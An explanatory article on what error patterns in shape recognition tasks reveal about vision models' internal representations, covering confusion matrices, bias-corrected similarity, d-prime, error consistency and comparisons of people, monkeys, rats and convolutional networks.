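# What error patterns on shape recognition tasks reveal about the internal representations of vision models

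## What counts as an error pattern and what counts as a representation

An error pattern is a record of which mistakes an observer makes on a recognition task, rather than how many. Psychologists have long used such records to study how people and animals see, reasoning that two things an observer keeps mixing up probably look alike to it in some way. More recently, researchers have applied the method to vision models, neural networks that take in an image's pixels and output a label. They show people and models the same pictures, compare the mistakes, and infer how the models represent shape.

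For example, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used an automatic technique called style transfer to cover a photograph of a cat with the surface of elephant skin. People still see a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4 per cent and "black swan" 9.6 per cent. The other 997 classes, including every kind of cat, shared roughly 0.1 per cent. For the original photograph, the same network put "tabby cat" first, at 71.1 per cent.

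At least two explanations fit the answer "Indian elephant", and the answer alone isn't enough to decide between them. The cat's shape may be missing from the network's internal activity, so that nothing there distinguishes this picture from any other expanse of elephant skin. Or the shape may be present, but the last step of the computation gives it almost no weight. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) separates how far a network represents shape from how much shape contributes to its decisions.

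### Representation, readout and kinds of shape

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a stack of layers that each compute a long list of numbers from the list before it. The *internal representation* of an image is the activity it produces in the intermediate layers, together with the distances between that activity and the activity other images produce. The *readout* is the last step, which turns the internal representation into an answer. Networks like ResNet-50 have a simple readout that gives each class *k* the score *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ, where *h* is the list of numbers in the last intermediate layer, and the weights *w*ₖ and the constant *b*ₖ come from training. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

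This makes the two explanations of the elephant answer easier to tell apart, at least in principle. Suppose we keep the elephant skin and replace the cat's outline with a car's. If *h* barely changes, the shape is missing from that layer. If *h* changes a lot but the scores barely change, because the weights on the components that changed are close to zero or cancel out, the shape is present but unused.

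Some networks come without a readout of this kind. The comparison of 52 models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) includes networks that learned from images without labels, and the researchers had to train a linear classifier on top of each before it could name anything. The same trick serves as a test. A property is *decodable* if a simple classifier, trained for the purpose, can recover it from the internal representation, whether or not the network uses it. (The word "simple" matters here. The raw pixels already contain the cat's outline, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could dig it out of almost anything.)

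Geirhos and colleagues use "silhouette" for an object's outer contour and "object shape" for the broader set of contours, including inner ones, that describe its three-dimensional form. Shape in this broad sense includes both local and configural shape, and an image can keep one while losing the other. *Local shape* is the form of small parts or short stretches of outline, such as the curve of a bicycle's tyre, regardless of where they are in the object. *Configural shape* is the arrangement of the parts relative to one another. Stacking the bicycle's wheels on top of its saddle would preserve most of the local shape but destroy the configural shape.

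*Texture* is surface pattern that stays roughly the same when pieces of the surface are moved about. Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, and they note that by this definition a picture full of bottles counts as a texture, even though a single bottle is an object. A texture can therefore contain local shapes, and a network that classifies by "texture" may be relying partly on small contours, such as the wrinkles in elephant skin.

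### Confusion matrices and what pooling loses

A confusion matrix is the usual way to lay out errors. It has a row for each true class and a column for each answer. The example below uses invented counts for an observer who names 50 silhouettes from each of three classes.

| True class | Answer "cat" | Answer "elephant" | Answer "bottle" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40 | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| Elephant | 3 | 46 | 1 | 50 |
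| Bottle | 1 | 5 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 44 | 60 | 46 | 150 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 130 of 150, so accuracy is about 87 per cent. Each row shows how the observer classified the images of one class. Of the 50 cats, the observer labelled nine as elephants and one as a bottle. Ma and Peters (2020) explain in *A neural network walks into a lab* that a high count off the diagonal means the observer easily mistakes one class for another. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how an observer sees, because swapping the nine and the one in the top row would leave accuracy unchanged even though the observer would then mistake more cats for bottles than for elephants.

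Each column shows how an observer uses an answer. This one said "elephant" 60 times when there were only 50 elephants, so it may have called some of those nine cats elephants because it favours that answer, and not because cats look like elephants. Real networks can favour one answer to an extreme degree. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, added heavy random noise to photographs from sixteen classes and found that two networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, answered "bottle" to almost every image. They measured this bias with the entropy of the answers, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that went to class *i*. The entropy is 4 bits when answers are spread evenly over sixteen classes, and it was close to 0 for these two networks. A plausible explanation is that the noise drives the activity into some region that the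 readout happens to label "bottle", which is more likely than trucks, dogs and clocks all having bottle-like representations.

A confusion matrix is *class-level* data because it pools the errors over all images of a class. *Image-level* data keep the images separate but pool over all the observers who saw each image. *Trial-level* data pool nothing, so each entry is one observer's answer to one image on one occasion.

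Pooling answers by category can hide a complete disagreement between observers. Suppose two observers see the same ten cat silhouettes and each call five of them "dog". Their rows in the confusion matrix are identical. But if one fails on silhouettes 1 to 5 and the other on 6 to 10, they have no failures in common, and whatever makes a cat hard to recognise must differ between them. Pooling people's answers to each image hides whether each person answers consistently. If half of a group call a silhouette a dog, each person may always give the same answer, or everyone may switch between answers. Ma and Peters note that people typically vary in their answers when a stimulus is repeated, whereas a standard network varies only if a source of randomness is added.

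In a 1964 paper on hearing, the psychologist David Green argued that psychophysics (the measurement of how perception depends on the stimulus) should predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. He called this "molecular" analysis, and he called the analysis of aggregates "molar". Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that confusion matrices are molar, as part of their case for comparing people and networks trial by trial.

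Error consistency measures agreement image by image, but it records only whether each answer was right or wrong. If two observers misclassify the same picture of a cat, one as "dog" and the other as "truck", they count as agreeing. A confusion matrix would record the two different wrong answers, but not which pictures they were given for.

The design of an experiment also limits how finely errors can be compared. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues drew a separate random set of photographs for each participant and never showed anyone the same photograph twice. This is enough for a confusion matrix, but it gives little basis for comparing two people picture by picture, and no basis for telling whether a person would give the same answer to the same photograph again. In the 2018 experiment with pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, every participant saw the same 1,280 images, so the trial-level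 analysis of 2020 could reuse those data.

### The sixteen-category test

Several of the experiments that compare people with networks share one procedure. The participant looks at a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, then at the image for 200, then at a mask of random noise for another 200. A grid of sixteen icons follows for 1,500 milliseconds, and the participant clicks on one: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven or truck. A trial thus lasts 2.2 seconds and a session of 1,280 trials 47 minutes. (The main text of the 2018 texture study gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but its appendix gives 200, and its total of 2.2 seconds only works with 200.)

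The short exposure and the mask make the comparison between people and networks fairer. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, explain that standard networks process an image in a single forward pass, while the brain has many feedback connections. People can recognise an ordinary photograph within 200 milliseconds, and a noise mask shown immediately afterwards reduces the influence of feedback as much as an experimenter can. Without these precautions, a difference in errors might only reflect the extra time people had.

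The categories pose a second fairness problem. A standard ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, including over a hundred dog breeds, while most people say "dog" rather than "German shepherd". The researchers therefore use WordNet, a database that groups words by kind, to map the network's answers to sixteen broader categories, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Only 227 of the 1,000 classes fall under one of these categories, and they discard the rest. For the elephant-skinned cat, this removes the 26.4 per cent that the network assigned to "indri".

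The method used to combine the remaining probabilities can change a network's answer. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the fine classes within a category. *Beyond accuracy* and *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* averaged them instead. Suppose a network gives 0.4 per cent to each of 100 dog breeds and 15 per cent to each of two kinds of elephant. Summing gives 40 per cent for dog and 30 per cent for elephant, so the answer is "dog". Averaging gives 0.4 per cent for dog and 15 per cent for elephant, so the answer is "elephant".

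Averaging the fine-class probabilities is justified if the sixteen categories are equally likely at test time, and so are the fine classes within each category. If the fine classes were equally common in training, the network's probability for a fine class is proportional to how well the image fits that class. At test time, a category with *n* fine classes splits its 1/16 probability equally among them, which multiplies each one's contribution by 1/*n*. Adding up these contributions amounts to taking the average. Summing the original probabilities would favor "dog" merely because ImageNet has so many breeds.

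Researchers could also retrain the last layer to give sixteen answers directly. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* argues against this because any training involves choices that may bias the result, and because the last layer of one network, ShuffleNet, contains more than half of its parameters. Ma and Peters are more willing to train a new readout but want to train it as little as possible. With enough retraining, almost any network could do the task perfectly, and researchers could no longer use the test to learn about the original network.

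### From errors to representations

To infer a representation from errors, researchers use a hypothesis about the representation to predict certain errors, observe those errors, and rule out other explanations. Most of the difficulty is in ruling out other explanations.

Take the hypothesis that ImageNet-trained networks represent surface pattern and nothing of an object's outline. It predicts that they will be lost on silhouettes, solid black shapes with no surface pattern inside. In the data behind *Beyond accuracy*, networks named 54 per cent of the silhouettes correctly on average and people 75 per cent. So the networks did worse than people, but guessing would give only 6.25 per cent, and the hypothesis in this bare form looks false. Some information about the outline does reach the answer when no texture competes with it. (Whether that is local or configural shape, the percentage cannot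 settle.)

The observation is still consistent with a milder hypothesis, that networks represent outlines poorly. But these networks learned from photographs, so the drop might only show that silhouettes are unlike anything in their training. Geirhos and colleagues raise this objection to their own silhouette results, which is why they also tested pictures like the elephant-skinned cat, whose image statistics they regard as natural. They made these pictures using only object and texture images that all four of their networks had classified correctly, to rule out the possibility that a network could not recognise the original cat or skin.

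The readout is harder to rule out. Every answer passes through it, so no choice of images can directly show what the model represented before that stage. That requires measuring the intermediate activity, or training a new classifier on it to test whether shape can be decoded.

Two systems could make exactly the same errors and still use different strategies. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this in *Beyond accuracy* with two methods for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one element, puts the smaller ones on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, and repeats this within each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both produce the same sorted list, although an observer who could see the intermediate steps would be able to tell them apart. Similar errors are therefore a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy.

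"Necessary" also needs a qualification, because their claim concerns whole strategies, from image to answer, and does not carry over to the internal representation alone. If a network's 1,000 probabilities are converted into sixteen categories by averaging instead of summing, the errors will differ on some pictures even though the internal representation is identical.

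## Confusions between letters and between objects in people, animals and networks

Janini, Hamblin and colleagues (2022) trace efforts to measure how alike letters look back more than a century in *General object-based features account for letter perception*. Letters suit the method well because there are only 26 of them, every literate adult knows them all, and people often misidentify them when they are faint or blurred. As with the extra "elephant" answers, though, some mistakes may come from a habit of favoring one answer rather than from a resemblance between letters.

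### Separating similarity from bias

The similarity-choice model, which grew out of work by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce in the 1950s and 1960s, separates the two. It gives the probability of answering *j* when the letter is *i* as

P(*j* | *i*) = *b*ⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *b*ₖ *s*ᵢₖ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of letters *i* and *j*, *b*ⱼ is the observer's bias towards the answer *j*, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Similarity is symmetric, so O is as similar to Q as Q is to O, and every letter has a similarity of 1 to itself. Only the ratios between the biases matter, so we can scale the biases to add up to 1.

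Suppose O and Q are the only letters in the experiment, their similarity is 0.25, and the two answers have equal biases of 0.5. When the observer sees an O, the answer "Q" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and the answer "O" has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The probability of calling an O "Q" is therefore 0.125 / 0.625, or 20 per cent, and the probability of calling a Q "O" is the same.

Suppose the bias is now 0.8 for "O" and 0.2 for "Q". A Q then produces a weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for "O" and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "Q", so the observer gets half of the Qs wrong. An O produces a weight of 0.8 for "O" and 0.05 for "Q", so the observer gets only 6 per cent of the Os wrong. Mistaking a Q for an O is now more than eight times as common as the reverse, although the letters look the same to the observer as before.

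To recover the similarity from the errors, multiply the two error rates, divide by the product of the two correct rates, and take the square root:

*s* = √[ P(Q | O) P(O | Q) / ( P(O | O) P(Q | Q) ) ]

For the biased observer, this is the square root of (0.059 × 0.5) / (0.941 × 0.5), which is again 0.25. The biases cancel because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of this fraction, and the sums in the model's denominator cancel for the same reason.

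With two letters, the model is almost impossible to refute, because it has one similarity and one ratio of biases to fit two error rates. With all 26 letters, it has 325 similarities and 25 free biases to fit 650 error rates, which leaves 300 ways for the data to contradict it. For example, it predicts that the product of the rates for calling O "Q", Q "G" and G "O" equals the product of the rates for calling O "G", G "Q" and Q "O". If the two products differ, response bias can't explain the difference.

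The model also assumes that an observer's bias is the same whichever letter is on the screen, and that the odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on which other answers are available. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. Someone who learns that the experiment includes Q may start looking for tails, which would change how similar O and C appear.

Even if the model fits, *s* doesn't by itself measure distance in the internal representation. ResNet-50 turns its class scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probability of class *k* is therefore proportional to *e*^*b*ₖ times *e*^(*w*ₖ · *h*), where *b*ₖ is here the constant in the readout. The first factor acts as a response bias. The second corresponds to the similarity, but depends on the readout weights *w*ₖ as well as the internal representation *h*. Correcting a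 network's errors for bias removes only the constant, so the corrected errors still reflect the readout weights.

### From similarities to a map

Shepard proposed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance in a psychological space, *s* = *e*^(−*d*). If O and Q have a similarity of 0.25, the distance between them is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If X has a similarity of 0.01 to O and 0.02 to Q, its distances from them are about 4.61 and 3.91, and the three letters can be drawn as the corners of a triangle on a flat page.

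There are 325 distances between pairs of the 26 letters, and a flat map is unlikely to reproduce them all exactly. *Multidimensional scaling* searches for the arrangement that fits them most closely. It starts with the letters in arbitrary positions, compares each distance on the map with the distance in the data, and moves the points until the total squared mismatch stops shrinking. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions. The map fits equally well after any rotation, so only the distances are meaningful, and interpreting the horizontal axis as "roundness" requires further evidence.

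A map also imposes a constraint that the similarity-choice model doesn't. If O and Q have a similarity of 0.25, and so do Q and G, then the distance between O and G can be at most the sum of the other two distances, so their similarity must be at least 0.0625. Real similarities may break this rule if each pair is alike in a different way. Janini and colleagues note that early attempts to infer the features of letters from such data gave results that were hard to interpret.

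### Letters in people and in networks

People repeatedly confuse certain letters. *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*, which tested letter recognition at different levels of noise, found that people mixed up E and F. It also cites earlier work in which people did poorly on D, G, O, Q and U because they confused them with one another. The researchers expected people in the online experiment to guess correctly one time in nine when they couldn't identify a letter. For most letters the rate was closer to one in two, presumably because people could rule out most of the alternatives even when they saw the letter badly.

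*Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition* describes a network that learned to read printed letters in various sizes and fonts. When its inputs were visually degraded, its confusion matrix was similar to that of people viewing degraded letters in the same font. The network's matrix depended on the font, so at least part of the pattern must come from the shapes of the printed letters.

Janini and colleagues tested whether people also have features specially tuned to letters by comparing two copies of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes, and the other was trained only to name letters.

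The human data were response times, because people reading clear letters make too few errors to analyse (participants in one of the tasks were right 97.2 per cent of the time). In a visual search task, 222 people looked for the odd letter out, such as an "a" among five "b"s, in 20 fonts. A longer search indicated that the letters looked more alike. In a categorisation task, 517 people judged whether each letter was a given target, such as an "a", and the measure was how long they took to reject other letters. The two tasks gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.71 across letter pairs.

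The researchers then measured the distances between letters in each layer of both networks and correlated them with the human data. Most studies of confusions don't examine the internal representation directly in this way. In both tasks, the object-trained network matched people better in layers three to seven. Its best layer reached a correlation of 0.69 with the search data, whose reliability was 0.89. Distances in the letter-trained network's last three layers had little or no relation to the search times, and even its best layer didn't consistently beat raw pixels or an untrained AlexNet.

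The letter-trained network named 95.2 per cent of letters correctly, and a simple classifier could tell pairs of letters apart with 95 to 97 per cent accuracy from layers 3 to 7 of the object-trained network. But the two networks arranged the letters quite differently in their later layers, where the distances between letters in one network correlated with those in the other at only about 0.3. We can therefore infer little about which letters a system represents as similar from how well it recognises them.

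Janini and colleagues argue that people probably read letters with general visual features, and that learning to read may mostly build a new readout on top of them. In support, none of their attempts to add letter training to the object-trained network improved its match to people.

The evidence about people is indirect, since a network whose distances resemble people's may compute them differently. The match also doesn't show which kind of shape matters. The researchers suggest that local shape may account for much of the match, because networks trained on ImageNet tend to represent local contours and texture more than global shape.

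### Objects in people, macaques and networks

*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compared people, macaques and networks on objects instead of letters. The researchers used 3D models to make 100 greyscale images of each of 24 objects, including a zebra, a camel and a dog. Every image showed the object at a random position, size and angle against an unrelated natural scene, so the background gave no clue to the answer.

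On each trial the observer saw one image for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two pictures, one of the correct object and one of another. The 24 objects made 276 possible pairs, which came up in random order. The researchers collected about 927,000 trials from 1,472 people online and 836,000 from five macaques, who worked on touchscreens in their home cages for drops of juice.

They tested six networks, including AlexNet, ResNet and Inception-v3. They kept each network's internal representation fixed and trained a new linear readout for the 24 objects on the layer just before the original readout.

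To separate sensitivity from bias, they used the index *d*′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate), where *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. An observer who says "dog" to 84 per cent of dogs and 16 per cent of camels has a *d*′ of about 2. An observer who says "dog" to 98 per cent of dogs and half of the camels has about the same *d*′.

The researchers then correlated each system's pattern of *d*′ values with that of the pooled human data and divided the result by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A perfect copy of the human pool would score 1.0, however noisy the data.

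| Pattern compared with people's | Networks | Macaques | Separate group of five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of each pair of objects | All above 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Difficulty of each image | 0.62 (Inception-v3) | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Difficulty of each image against each alternative | 0.53 (Inception-v3) | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The networks' confusions between pairs of objects resembled people's at least as closely as the macaques' did. People, macaques and networks all often confused camels with dogs, for example. These results agreed with earlier ones, including those in *Comparison of Object Recognition Behavior in Human and Monkey* (Rajalingham, Schmidt and DiCarlo, 2015), which tested two macaques.

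The image-level rows remove the effect of the object by subtracting its average *d*′ from the *d*′ of each image. If camels average 1.5 and one camel picture has 0.5, that picture's value is −1. About half of the variation in difficulty between images remained after this subtraction, and the networks accounted for less of it than the macaques did. Squaring the scores in these rows gives the share of explainable variation each system accounts for, about 38 per cent for Inception-v3 and 59 per cent for the macaques.

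Rajalingham and colleagues tried to improve Inception-v3's match by blurring the edges of its visual field as a retina does, changing the type of readout, giving the readout more training images, and training the whole network on images like those in the test. None of these changes helped significantly. The failure of the readout changes is some evidence that the problem lay in the internal representation, although they tried only a few readouts, all on the same layer.

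The mismatches were also systematic. Copies of Inception-v3 with different random starting weights shared 79 per cent of the variation in image difficulty that human difficulties did not predict. Networks with different architectures shared 70 per cent. Adding synthetic images to the training reduced the overlap to 57 per cent, so in this comparison changing the training images had a larger effect than changing the architecture.

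All six networks are now historical, so their scores shouldn't stand in for those of current models. Among the original architectures, more accurate networks also matched people better image by image (*r* = 0.97), but the modified versions of Inception-v3 showed no such relationship, so greater accuracy may not close the gap between networks and people.

A newer experiment suggests that people and monkeys may be separate targets for models to match. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which three monkeys learned more than ten rules for sorting images over roughly 315,000 trials. The monkeys extended rules such as animate versus inanimate to new images, but failed on Eastern versus Western objects, which people handled well. Their behaviour was closest to that of networks trained on images alone, while people's was closest to that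 of networks trained to align images with language. The experiment measured which rule a learner picks up, so it can't show whether newer networks would also find the same camel pictures hard.

### How the stimuli can produce a match

Two systems can confuse the same classes simply because those classes look alike. Any system that registers the outlines of animals will probably have more trouble telling a camel from a dog than from a wrench. Averaging over 100 pictures of each class also hides differences in how the systems handle a particular angle or background.

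*A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Nouri, 2025) shows that identifying handwritten characters can take little visual processing. Nouri used a fixed formula to replace each character with two edge maps, one of horizontal and one of vertical changes in brightness. A network with no learned spatial filters then classified the maps, naming 92.5 per cent of letters and 98.54 per cent of digits correctly.

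The network confused characters that look alike. It labelled 187 instances of I as L and 221 of L as I, and it labelled 125 instances of G as Q and 51 of Q as G. Among digits, it mixed up 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. G and Q are also in the group of letters that people confuse, so a researcher who saw only these errors might conclude that the network had human-like features. Nouri didn't compare the network with people, and its classifier did learn about 2.27 million parameters, but the example illustrates how shared confusions can come from the geometry of the characters.

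As a partial safeguard in the object experiment, Rajalingham and colleagues ran the same analysis on raw pixels and on a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. These scored 0.41 and 0.57 on pairs of objects, well below the networks. So the networks' match reflects something beyond pixels and simple edges, at least for objects that vary in position and angle. But many richer representations would also make camels and dogs similar, and these controls can't distinguish between them.

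A *confusion difference matrix* shows class-level errors in more detail. It is made by converting the counts in two observers' confusion matrices to percentages, then subtracting one matrix from the other, cell by cell. Suppose people call 80 per cent of gorilla pictures "gorilla", 15 per cent "chimpanzee" and 5 per cent something else, while a network's figures are 50, 30 and 20. Subtracting the human row from the network's gives −30, +15 and +15.

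The +15 for "chimpanzee" may only reflect the network's lower accuracy, rather than a special weakness. Comparing errors as shares of all errors corrects for this difference in accuracy. Chimpanzees account for 75 per cent of the human errors and 60 per cent of the network's, so the network's errors are less concentrated on chimpanzees.

*Seeing eye-to-eye?* (van Dyck and Gruber, 2020) compared the errors that 65 people and three networks made when telling apart seven kinds of primate. The test images had a whirl-shaped distortion or a strong colour cast. People got a median of 74 per cent right, and the networks got between 46 and 52 per cent. The paper reports that the errors of people and networks were independent of each other.

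The tests were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the class-level match in the object experiment. The distortions were new to the networks, which had seen only 15 training images of each primate. The three networks together made about 129 errors on just 84 test images, an average of about three for each of the 42 off-diagonal cells of the matrix. With so few errors, noise could easily hide a real correlation.

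### Marmosets, rats and the layers of a network

Image-level agreement faces a similar objection, because some pictures may be hard for everyone. Kell, Bokor and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior*. They tested marmosets, small monkeys whose brains weigh about 8 grams, compared with about 1,500 grams for a human brain, on 400 images of four objects from the macaque experiment. Five marmosets averaged 80 per cent correct, and people averaged 94 per cent.

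Images that were hard for marmosets tended to be hard for people too, with a correlation of 0.73 after correction for noise. The correlation was 0.77 between macaques and people, and 0.88 between individual people. AlexNet was as accurate as the marmosets, but its correlation with people was only 0.52. Kell and colleagues conclude that the agreement between species doesn't follow automatically from doing the task well, and may reflect common principles in their brains.

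The comparison with AlexNet supports the first part of this. But 0.52 is far from zero, so much of the agreement probably comes from pictures that are hard for almost any system. The rest could reflect many things that primates share and AlexNet lacks, such as how their eyes sample an image or how they process shape.

Researchers have also used networks to find out how much processing rats' performance on recognition tasks requires. In a well-known experiment, rats learned to tell two rendered objects apart and then recognised them at new sizes and angles. Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, trained a linear classifier on each layer of AlexNet and of a deeper network, VGG16, using the same views the rats had learned from. The first layer was enough for almost perfect recognition of the new views, and even raw pixels gave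 89 per cent accuracy.

The rats' success on this task doesn't show that they recognise objects regardless of viewpoint the way people do. Their errors are more informative than their accuracy. The network's first layer explained only about 35 to 50 per cent of the variation in the rats' performance across sizes and angles, while later convolutional layers explained over 80 per cent. In another experiment, with a reference object and 11 distractors, the first layer alone explained about 85 per cent.

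For that second experiment, Vinken and Op de Beeck could also account for both good and poor performers from the same early layer by weighting its features differently. A difference in readout was therefore enough to explain the rats' different errors, without a difference in representation. The original researchers had instead inferred that the better rats used more advanced shape processing.

In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (Schnell, Leemans and colleagues, 2023), 11 rats and 45 people learned to choose a concave shape with three aligned spheres over a convex one with misaligned spheres. The researchers then tested them on transformed versions of the shapes, including pairs chosen because a network's early layers did well on them and its late layers did badly, or the reverse.

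Rats did better on the pairs that favoured early layers (65 against 56 per cent), and people did better on those that favoured late layers. Across all 287 image pairs, the correlation between difficulty for rats and difficulty for people was only 0.18, while the maximum that the reliability of the data allowed was about 0.60. People's performance was most closely related to the network's last, fully connected layers, and rats' performance to its late convolutional layers.

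The fit for rats was loose, however. All the layers together explained 10 per cent of the variation in the rats' performance, and differences in brightness correlated with performance at 0.39. A network layer may therefore fit best because it preserves brightness, or some other simple property the animal is using, rather than because the animal has a representation like that layer's.

### Reading shape sensitivity from a network's answers

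In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) drew one of the more optimistic conclusions about networks and shape. They showed people and three networks drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in greyscale and as silhouettes. The networks named roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 per cent in greyscale and by a further 30 per cent for silhouettes, but stayed far above chance. People also did worst on silhouettes.

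Some of the networks' errors made sense as confusions of shape, such as labeling a bee "grasshopper", but others didn't, such as labeling a lion "whistle". Kubilius and colleagues took the shape confusions as further evidence that the networks classify objects primarily by shape.

A silhouette contains only an outline, so any sensible mistake about it will look like a mistake about shape. A network that relied on texture whenever it was available could still call a bee's silhouette a grasshopper. Like the silhouette results in *Beyond accuracy*, such mistakes show only that networks can use an outline when no texture competes with it.

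A second experiment examined both the networks' answers and the distances between images in their layers. It used nine invented shapes that combined three overall proportions (tall, square or wide) with three kinds of contour (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People and the networks' upper layers grouped the shapes by contour, whereas a pixel comparison grouped them by proportions. In a similar test with letters from six invented fonts, the networks explained as much of the variation in people's similarity judgements as the noise in the data allowed.

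This is better evidence because texture can't explain it and it doesn't depend on the networks' labels. But spikes and smooth curves are local shape features, and much of a font's style probably is local shape too. The networks could pass both tests without representing how the parts of an object are arranged.

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested whether networks show well-known perceptual effects by restating each effect as a comparison of distances between activity patterns. For example, left-right mirror images such as b and d look more alike to people than up-down mirror images such as b and p, so a network that shares this effect should have closer activity patterns for left-right pairs. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the effect grew stronger through the layers, and it was missing from the same network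 with random weights.

After training, VGG-16 didn't show people's sensitivity to the natural parts of objects or their priority for global shape over local detail. The untrained network did give priority to global shape, so learning to classify objects seems to have removed this effect.

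## Whether people and networks fail on the same pictures

Rajalingham and colleagues pooled many people's answers before asking which images were hard. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues compared individual observers trial by trial, checking one person's mistakes against another person's or a network's. Their measure, error consistency, is now a standard way to score how human-like a vision model's behaviour is. The score depends on more than whether two observers fail on the same pictures, so the calculation comes before the results here.

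### How error consistency works

The calculation starts from the *observed agreement*, the share of pictures on which two observers are either both right or both wrong. This share depends mostly on how accurate the observers are. Two observers who each get 95 per cent of the pictures right agree on at least 90 per cent of them, even if they never fail on the same picture.

The next step is to work out how often two *independent* observers with the same accuracies would agree. Independent means that knowing whether one observer got a picture right tells us nothing about whether the other did. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, both are right with probability *p*₁*p*₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). The expected agreement *E* is the sum:

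*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

A kappa of 1 means the two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more often than independent observers would. A negative kappa means they tend to fail on different pictures.

Suppose a person names 75 per cent of silhouettes correctly and a network names 54 per cent. The agreement expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52. If they agree on 60 per cent of the silhouettes, kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.17. In a set of 160 silhouettes, they would agree on 96, compared with about 83 expected by chance.

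(These accuracies are the averages that the main text of *Beyond accuracy* gives for people and networks. The network figure looks like a slip. In the paper's own table the sixteen networks average 45 per cent, and 54 per cent is the score of ResNet-50. Even 45 per cent is far above guessing.)

This person and this network cannot reach a kappa of 1. The person gets 21 per cent more of the pictures right, so the two must disagree on at least 21 per cent of them. Their agreement is therefore at most 0.79, and kappa is at most 0.27 / 0.48, or 0.56.

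Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a ceiling on kappa that depends only on the gap *d* between the two accuracies. The observed agreement is at most 1 − *d*. The expected agreement is at least (1 − *d*²)/2, a minimum reached when the accuracies lie equally far above and below 50 per cent. Together, these bounds give κ ≤ (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²). The ceiling is 0.60 for a gap of 0.21, slightly looser than the exact figure above, and 0.12 for a gap of 0.6.

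Kappa can also be low when the pictures differ little in difficulty. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group the elements of a picture, rewrites kappa as twice the covariance between the two observers' records of right and wrong answers, divided by 1 − *E*. Kappa therefore measures whether the same pictures are difficult for both. If every picture were equally difficult and observers failed only through random lapses, two observers with identical strategies would have a kappa of about 0. The claim by Geirhos and colleagues that zero error consistency implies different strategies thus holds only if some pictures are reliably harder than others. Since people do lapse, the kappa between two people is a fairer target for a network than 1.

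### Sixteen networks and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues reused the pictures and human answers from the 2018 texture study. Ten people had seen 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A cue-conflict answer counted as correct only if it named the shape. The researchers gave the same pictures to sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet (2012) and versions of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, Inception and SqueezeNet.

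On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a much older network. The networks' kappas with people were also close to zero on line drawings.

The networks agreed with one another far more than people did. The highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings, even though the two networks have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. They named 24 and 20 per cent of the drawings correctly, so this kappa means that they were both right or both wrong on about 149 of the 160.

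Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy didn't have higher kappas with people on cue-conflict images or line drawings. They did on silhouettes, where ImageNet accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in kappa. On ordinary photographs, networks with higher accuracy had lower kappas, but only two people took part in that experiment.

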